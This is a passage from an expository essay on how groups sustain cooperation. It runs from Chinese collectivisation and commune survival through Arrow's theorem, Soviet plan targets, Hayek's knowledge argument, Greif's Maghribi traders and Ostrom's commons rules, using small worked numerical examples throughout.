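A member who slacks gains 0.58 in the first year. If the others respond by leaving, the slacker loses 0.22 in each later year. If they can't leave and respond by slacking too, the slacker loses 0.58 in each later year. Because the larger loss deters slacking more, members need a patience of only 0.5 to cooperate when they can't leave, compared with at least 0.73 when they can.

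Lin's argument therefore requires a further assumption, such as that members would carry out a threat to leave but not a threat to stop working. Without one, the right to leave protects people mainly after cooperation has failed. In this example, output falls by about 30% if members can return to farming alone, and by 90% if they cannot leave a collective where everyone slacks. So the right to leave could have prevented a disaster even if it did little to encourage hard work.

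Sun and Chen also summarise historical objections. James Kung found scant evidence that peasants had been free to leave before 1958. If they hadn't been, losing that freedom can't explain the collapse. Lin's side could reply that collective farms had already spread by 1957 without any collapse in productivity, which suggests that something important changed afterwards. Kung and Louis Putterman suggest instead, with partial evidence, that productivity hadn't collapsed by 1957 because many collectives had in practice handed the organisation of farm work back to households.

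The collapse is poor evidence about collectivist motives because it followed several simultaneous changes, including the creation of much larger collectives, and the weather was bad in 1960 and 1961. It also can't be used to isolate the effect of the right to leave, because the ban on leaving applied to the whole country at once and there were no comparable villages where people could still leave.

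### Costly requirements in American communes

Hundreds of communes appeared in the nineteenth-century United States. They were voluntary, unlike Chinese collectives, and had no national movement to help them, as kibbutzim did. Many required members to give up ordinary pleasures or take part in demanding rituals. The costly signalling theory of religion explains such requirements as a way to keep out free riders.

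Suppose a committed member expects to gain 10 from belonging to a commune, while someone who plans to live off the others for a few months expects to gain 4. If membership requires each of them to give up 6, the free rider stays away and the committed member still gains 4. This solves the problem of recognising trustworthy partners, which Gauthier's constrained maximisers also face. But ten committed members together give up 60, so the group benefits only if free riders would have reduced its gains by more than that.

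Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory on 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, using historical records to compare each commune's restrictions and rituals with how long it survived. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but greater demands made no clear difference among secular communes.

This result only partly supports the theory. If sacrifice worked simply by keeping free riders out, it should have helped secular communes too. Perhaps it works only when members think the sacrifice has a purpose beyond the group. Believers may find a daily service worthwhile in itself, for example, whereas atheists who have to give up coffee may soon question the rule.

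Later studies found similar differences. Ruffle and Sosis (2003) ran experiments with members of religious and secular kibbutzim and found that religious men, who take part in most of the collective prayer, were the most cooperative. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared 11 secular groups, including four demanding American student fraternities, and found that the costs of membership did not explain trust.

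The history of the communes can't show that strict requirements made them last. A commune with devoted members could demand more of them and would probably have survived anyway. One that lasted for decades also had more time to add rules and leave records of them. Even if the requirements did help, they may have done so by attracting people who already cared about the group or by making members care more once they had joined. Comparing communes therefore can't separate the effects of rules from those of motives.

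Survival is also a doubtful measure of group welfare. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter counted a commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, and critics objected that this ignored why people had joined. A commune might close after five years because its members had got what they wanted, or last for fifty because they had given up everything they needed to start again elsewhere.

Religion seems to matter less to the survival of more recent communes. Among 454 American communes, it had no significant direct effect on survival from 1995 to 2000, after allowing for other differences. Survival depended instead on the commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land. Owning land may hold a commune together, as common property did in kibbutzim, but already stable communes may also have been more likely to buy land.

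## Who sets the collective's goals, what it knows and whom it counts

In the models, the group's goal is a number that every agent knows and accepts. The members of a real commune, firm or village have to agree on a goal, find out what would advance it, and decide whose interests count.

### When a group has no single ranking

Suppose three villagers have money for one project and rank the options as follows:

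| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Well | Road | School |
| **Ben** | Road | School | Well |
| **Cleo** | School | Well | Road |

Ana and Cleo prefer the well to the road, Ana and Ben prefer the road to the school, and Ben and Cleo prefer the school to the well. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each villager's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that this can happen. If the village votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the project left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

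The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting methods can't escape the problem. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
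- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Adding up payoffs avoids Arrow's result because it uses more information, namely how much each person cares.

| | Well | Road | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Cleo** | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The road wins with a total of 16, but someone has to decide that Ana's 10 is worth as much as Ben's, and the villagers have to report their values honestly. If Cleo claims that the well is worth 8 to her instead of 5, the well's reported total rises to 18 and it wins. Cleo gets her second choice instead of her third, but the true total falls from 16 to 15.

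Three collectivists who knew the true figures and ranked the projects by their totals would all vote for the road, whatever they wanted for themselves. But if they disagreed about what is good for the village, their votes could form a cycle too. One might want the largest total, for example, and another the best result for the worst-off member.

### Managers who meet the target

A large collective also has to let some people act for the rest. Soviet ministries gave factories annual output targets, and managers earned bonuses for meeting them. In examples collected by the economist Alec Nove, factories made glass too thick when the plan measured it by weight and too thin when the plan measured it by area. A factory could meet a target of 100 tonnes with about 8,000 square metres of glass 5 millimetres thick, or with only about 4,000 square metres of glass 10 millimetres thick. The target was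 easy to measure and depended mostly on the factory's own work, but it did not meet the alignment requirement that Wolpert and Tumer set for a good reward.

Planners also tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 10 for meeting the target and 1 more for each unit above it. This year's target is 100 units, and the factory can make 105 this year but only 103 next year.

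| | Bonus this year | Bonus next year | Output over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 105, so the next target is 105 | 15 | 0 | 208 |
| Makes 101, so the next target is 101 | 11 | 12 | 204 |

The manager earns 23 by holding back and 15 by working at full capacity.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related weakness, the soft budget constraint. A state firm that spent more than it earned could expect a subsidy, a tax reduction or a loan it would never have to repay. Kornai and Ágnes Matits found that Hungarian state firms' profits before taxes and subsidies had little relation to their profits afterwards.

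Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later explained such rescues as a problem of commitment. In a simplified version, the state invests 10 in a factory that will earn 12 if the manager is careful. If the manager is careless, the factory will earn 8 if the state adds another 6, and nothing otherwise. By then the original 10 cannot be recovered, so a rescue gains 2 and closure gains nothing. A state that wants the best result for everyone from that point on will pay for the rescue. But over the whole project it loses 8 instead of gaining 2, and a manager who foresees the rescue has little reason to be careful. The state would do better if it could bind itself to close failing firms.

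Private firms can have soft budgets too, since governments in market economies also rescue banks and carmakers. The Soviet record also doesn't show how collectivist managers would have behaved, because the bonuses influenced managers who cared about their own income. A manager who cared only about the country's welfare would have ignored the weight target and made useful glass. But that manager would still have needed to know how thick the glass should be for each of thousands of customers.

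### What no single person knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the main difficulty in running an economy was that the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he granted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the facts. But one person knows of an idle machine, another of a worker with an unused skill, and a third of a ship about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and a central office can't collect them as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

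That person also needs to know how the decision fits in with what everyone else is doing, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. His example is a shortage of tin. Suppose three factories each use 10 tonnes at a price of 10 per tonne. Replacing a tonne of tin with another material would cost the first factory 12, the second 20 and the third 50. A mine then closes, and the supply falls from 30 tonnes to 20. If the price rises to 15, the first factory switches materials and the others keep using tin. The replacement costs 120 in total, which is the lowest cost possible. If a planner didn't know the factories' costs and cut each one's supply by a third, the replacements would cost about 273. When the price rises, no factory needs to know the others' costs or why tin has become scarce.

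This argument is more about knowledge than motives. Three collectivist factory managers would all be willing to give up tin for the common good, but without a price or some other message, they wouldn't know which of them should. If they had a price, they could use it just as effectively as selfish managers could. But it would sometimes mislead them, because prices reflect what buyers can pay. A poor clinic may lose its tin to a rich toymaker even if the clinic's patients need it more. Prices also leave out harm to people who aren't part of the sale, such as those living downstream from the mine.

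Hayek accepted that the adjustments are never perfect. He claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain valued features of the price system, such as people's freedom to choose their work and use their own knowledge. His argument is also stronger for a national economy than for a kibbutz of 440 people, who can learn much about each other's needs by talking.

### Planning with prices and messages

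In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange had already proposed that a socialist state could use prices without private owners. A planning board would announce prices, and managers of state firms would follow two rules: use the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus. In the tin example, the factories ask for 30 tonnes at a price of 10, but only 20 are available. The board can end the shortage without learning the factories' costs by raising the price to 15, at which point the first factory stops buying.

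Hayek objected that a board would change prices more slowly than traders do, and couldn't set a separate price for every variety of every product. He also doubted that managers would have enough reason to look for cheaper methods. Collectivist managers would have that reason, but the board would still be slower than traders to change prices. Lange later suggested that computers could solve the planners' equations directly. Computers could do the arithmetic, but someone would still have to supply and update the figures.

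In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members have exactly the same goal but different information. Each member follows a rule that assigns an action to each thing the member might observe. Marschak and Radner looked for the best set of rules, and could then calculate how much an extra message would be worth.

Suppose either of two drivers can make a delivery worth 10 to their team. Each driver's trip costs the team either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and each driver knows only their own cost. A second trip adds no value.

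| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Each driver goes if its own cost is 2 | 5.5 |
| Driver A always goes | 6 |
| A announces its cost, then A goes if it is 2 and B goes if it is 6 | 7 |
| Both announce their costs and the cheaper one goes | 7 |

Without messages, these perfectly public-spirited drivers average at most 6. Their best rule sometimes sends the more expensive driver, and the more responsive rule does worse because sometimes both drivers go and sometimes neither does. One message from A raises the average to 7, so it is worth sending if it costs less than 1. A message from B would then add nothing. The team therefore needs only a small part of its members' knowledge in one place, which partly answers Hayek.

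The answer depends on honesty. If A had to pay for its own trips and cared only about itself, it would always announce a cost of 6. Marschak and Radner leave out this problem by assuming a shared goal, which makes their theory a good test of how well a group can do with collectivist motives. They also assume that someone knows the possible costs and their probabilities well enough to design the rules. Hayek would say this second assumption removes much of the problem, since people often discover what matters only as circumstances change.

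### Collectivist cultures and collectivist institutions

Even a group with a clear goal and good information has to decide who belongs to it. People often call a society collectivist because its members feel strong obligations to their family, clan or ethnic group. This is different from the society having collectivist institutions, such as common property or equal pay. A merchant can trade for private profit in a collectivist culture, and nineteenth-century Americans founded communes in a fairly individualistic one.

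In *Cultural Beliefs and the Organization of Society*, Greif (1994) compared two groups of private merchants to see what difference culture makes. The Maghribis were Jewish traders around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and the Genoese traded in much the same area in the twelfth. Both sent goods abroad with agents who could easily steal them. A later version of the comparison, *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, models all the merchants and agents as self-interested, and the two societies differ only in what people expect of each other. In the collectivist society, no merchant hires an agent who has cheated any other merchant. In the individualistic one, only the victim reacts, and other merchants hire a cheat as readily as anyone else.

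Collective punishment lowers the wage needed to keep an agent honest. Suppose an agent can steal 10, values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, and has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing the job through bad luck. An unemployed agent earns nothing and has an even chance of finding work each year. By the model's logic, a merchant in the individualistic society has to pay about 5.95 a year to keep the agent honest. If nobody hires cheats, 1.08 is enough. Merchants join the boycott out of self-interest, because an agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by stealing again and would need a higher wage to stay honest.

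The same expectations discourage trade with outsiders. A Maghribi merchant couldn't be sure that a foreign agent's community would punish the agent for cheating a Maghribi, so he would have to offer higher pay. According to *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, the Maghribis didn't hire non-Maghribi Jews as agents even when they thought it would be very profitable. The Genoese didn't punish cheats collectively, so they didn't lose that protection by hiring foreigners. In one notary's records from 1155 to 1164, non-Genoese agents handled at least 18% of the money sent overseas through agents. Genoa also developed written contracts and permanent courts, which could protect dealings between strangers.

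The groups also divided their work differently. Of 119 Maghribi traders who appear more than once in the letters studied, almost 70% served both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21% of 190 Genoese trading families. In the model, a Maghribi merchant who cheated while working as an agent would lose the group's protection for his own goods. This made wealthier merchants safer to hire and left poorer people with fewer chances to work as agents. Genoese merchants more often hired poor agents, some of whom became rich.

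### The dispute over the letters

The evidence about the Maghribis comes mainly from letters that survived in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) argue that these letters don't show a coalition of the kind Greif described. They point out that Maghribis registered partnerships in court, took disputes to Jewish and Muslim judges, and did business with Muslims. They also doubt that news travelled fast or accurately enough for a boycott to work. In one case, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died.

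Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. For him, the issue is whether courts could make a distant agent honest. In all the sources his critics cite, he counts only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. He also argues that examples of Muslim partners don't refute a claim about how common such partners were. Edwards and Ogilvie themselves report that only two of the 97 traders in one leading merchant's letters were Muslims, though they find many more examples elsewhere.

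Some of the argument is about the meaning of single words. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote that people believed he had taken a Maghribi elder's money, and that nobody would go into business with him. Greif says that his own critics took a reference to a "court" to mean that Abūn had faced legal proceedings, but that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any gathering place.

In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, Bernstein (2019) used about 200 of the letters to propose a middle position. Traders had many ties within each trading centre and a few between centres. Such a network can spread news of a trader's conduct widely without a formal coalition or any power to expel members. Her account shows how reputation could have supported the trade, but not how much the trade depended on it. She also cites historians who found no evidence that the community ever excluded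 a full merchant.

The letters suggest that a trader with a bad reputation could lose business with people he hadn't harmed. The claim about culture is weaker, because the two groups of merchants differed in many other ways. Genoa had large numbers of immigrants and hundreds of traders overseas, and *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories* itself says that this made informal enforcement difficult. With larger numbers, the Maghribis might have turned to courts too, whatever their beliefs.

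### Trust in strangers and rivalry between groups

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi compared Japan, often described as collectivist, with the United States. Americans reported more trust in people in general. In a public goods experiment, Japanese students contributed less than American students when nobody could punish free riders, but the difference disappeared when players could pay for punishments. Yamagishi distinguished trust from assurance, the confidence that someone will cooperate because defecting would leave them worse off. A stable group in which people watch each other provides assurance, so its members have little need to learn whom to trust outside it. The result shows that people from a collectivist culture can cooperate less in a group of strangers than people from an individualistic one, though students from two countries are a narrow basis for a general theory.

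Loyalty may also make rival groups harder to reconcile. Chu (2004), in *Group-Oriented Values, Rules and Cooperation*, argues that cohesive groups may see a situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma when it isn't one, which could happen if each group resents the other's gains. Suppose two regions each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Each does best to cooperate if the other does. But if each region counts half of its rival's payoff as a loss to itself, mutual cooperation is worth 2, defecting against a cooperator 3, mutual defection 1, and cooperating alone −1.5. Each region then does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

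Chu suggests creating political groups that draw members from both sides. His examples are the reforms of Cleisthenes in ancient Athens, James Madison in America and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. These reforms changed many things at once, so they illustrate the idea without testing it. An advantage of this approach is that people don't have to give up group loyalty, only belong to a group with wider interests.

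### Users who make their own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that managed a shared resource without relying on strong altruism or direct state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had quarrelled over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they listed sites spaced far enough apart that a net at one wouldn't block the fish from the next. Every September they drew lots for starting positions. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day until May, so everyone had a turn at the best places. A fisher who found someone else at his site had a strong reason to object, so the rule needed little other enforcement.

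On the canals around Valencia in Spain, farmers take irrigation water in turn. The farmer next in line is best placed to see a violation, and he watches the one using the water because any delay holds up his own turn. In Holmström's team, by contrast, nobody can tell who slacked. The Valencia irrigators also elect the officials of a weekly court that settles disputes.

The fishers keep their own catches and the farmers their own harvests, but each group shares a set of rules. Ostrom didn't assume that they were purely selfish, but their arrangements work for people who mostly look after their own interests. She described failures too, such as the fishery at Bodrum, also in Turkey, where trawlers and tourist charter boats crowded in and the users never agreed on effective limits.

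From the arrangements that had lasted, Ostrom drew eight design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious violations.
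6. Users have a cheap, local way to settle disputes.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller units, each with its own responsibilities.

Several of these principles deal with problems that the models leave out. Users who help make the rules contribute local knowledge, and monitors who answer to the users have less chance to pursue their own ends. Small penalties for first offences limit the harm when someone breaks a rule by mistake, whereas cooperation based on a trigger strategy in a large group can collapse after a single error.

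Because Ostrom derived the principles partly from groups that had survived, others had to test them on different cases. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that the evidence generally supported the principles, though they split three of them into parts. In Nepal, Ostrom and her colleagues found that farmer-run irrigation systems generally delivered water more reliably than government-run ones, even though the government agencies often had better equipment. In laboratory versions of the problem, groups did especially well when they could talk and choose their own system of penalties.

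The laboratory results are the best evidence that such rules cause cooperation, although the stakes were small. Field evidence of this is weaker because a village whose people already trust each other may find it easier both to make rules and to protect its water, and because farmers may take over the systems that are easiest to run. The evidence therefore supports self-government as a workable option more strongly than it supports any one of the eight principles.

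### Putting the rules inside the model

To describe such groups, a model has to let its agents choose the rules before they play. Suppose ten farmers share a canal, and each earns 10 by taking a fair share of water. Taking extra earns a farmer 3 more but reduces each of the others' earnings by 1, so if everyone does it, each earns only 4. The farmers can vote to hire a guard at a cost of 1 each, who catches half of those who take extra and fines them 8. The expected fine of 4 is more than the gain of 3, so all ten take their fair share and each earns 9 after paying for the guard. Because 9 is more than 4, individualists would vote for the guard and then obey the rule.

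The model should also include the guard's payoff. If the guard accepts a bribe of 2 to overlook a violation, taking extra has an expected cost of only 1, so every farmer does it. After paying the bribes and the guard's wages, each farmer earns 2, half of what they earned without a guard. A complete model would therefore include who can dismiss the guard. It would also include how the farmers choose between several rules when their votes might form a cycle.

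It would also have to state what each person can observe. A fair share depends on the soil and the crop, which each farmer knows best and may misreport. The guard may also fine honest farmers by mistake. If this happens more than one time in eight, taking extra becomes worthwhile again, because staying honest no longer avoids enough of the fines.

Finally, whoever builds the model has to decide whose welfare counts. Suppose the ten farmers could dig a second channel that would earn each of them 1 more but cost a village downstream 15. Ten individualists would vote for it, and so would ten collectivists who counted only the farmers. Collectivists who also counted the villagers would vote against it, because the total for everyone would fall by 5.
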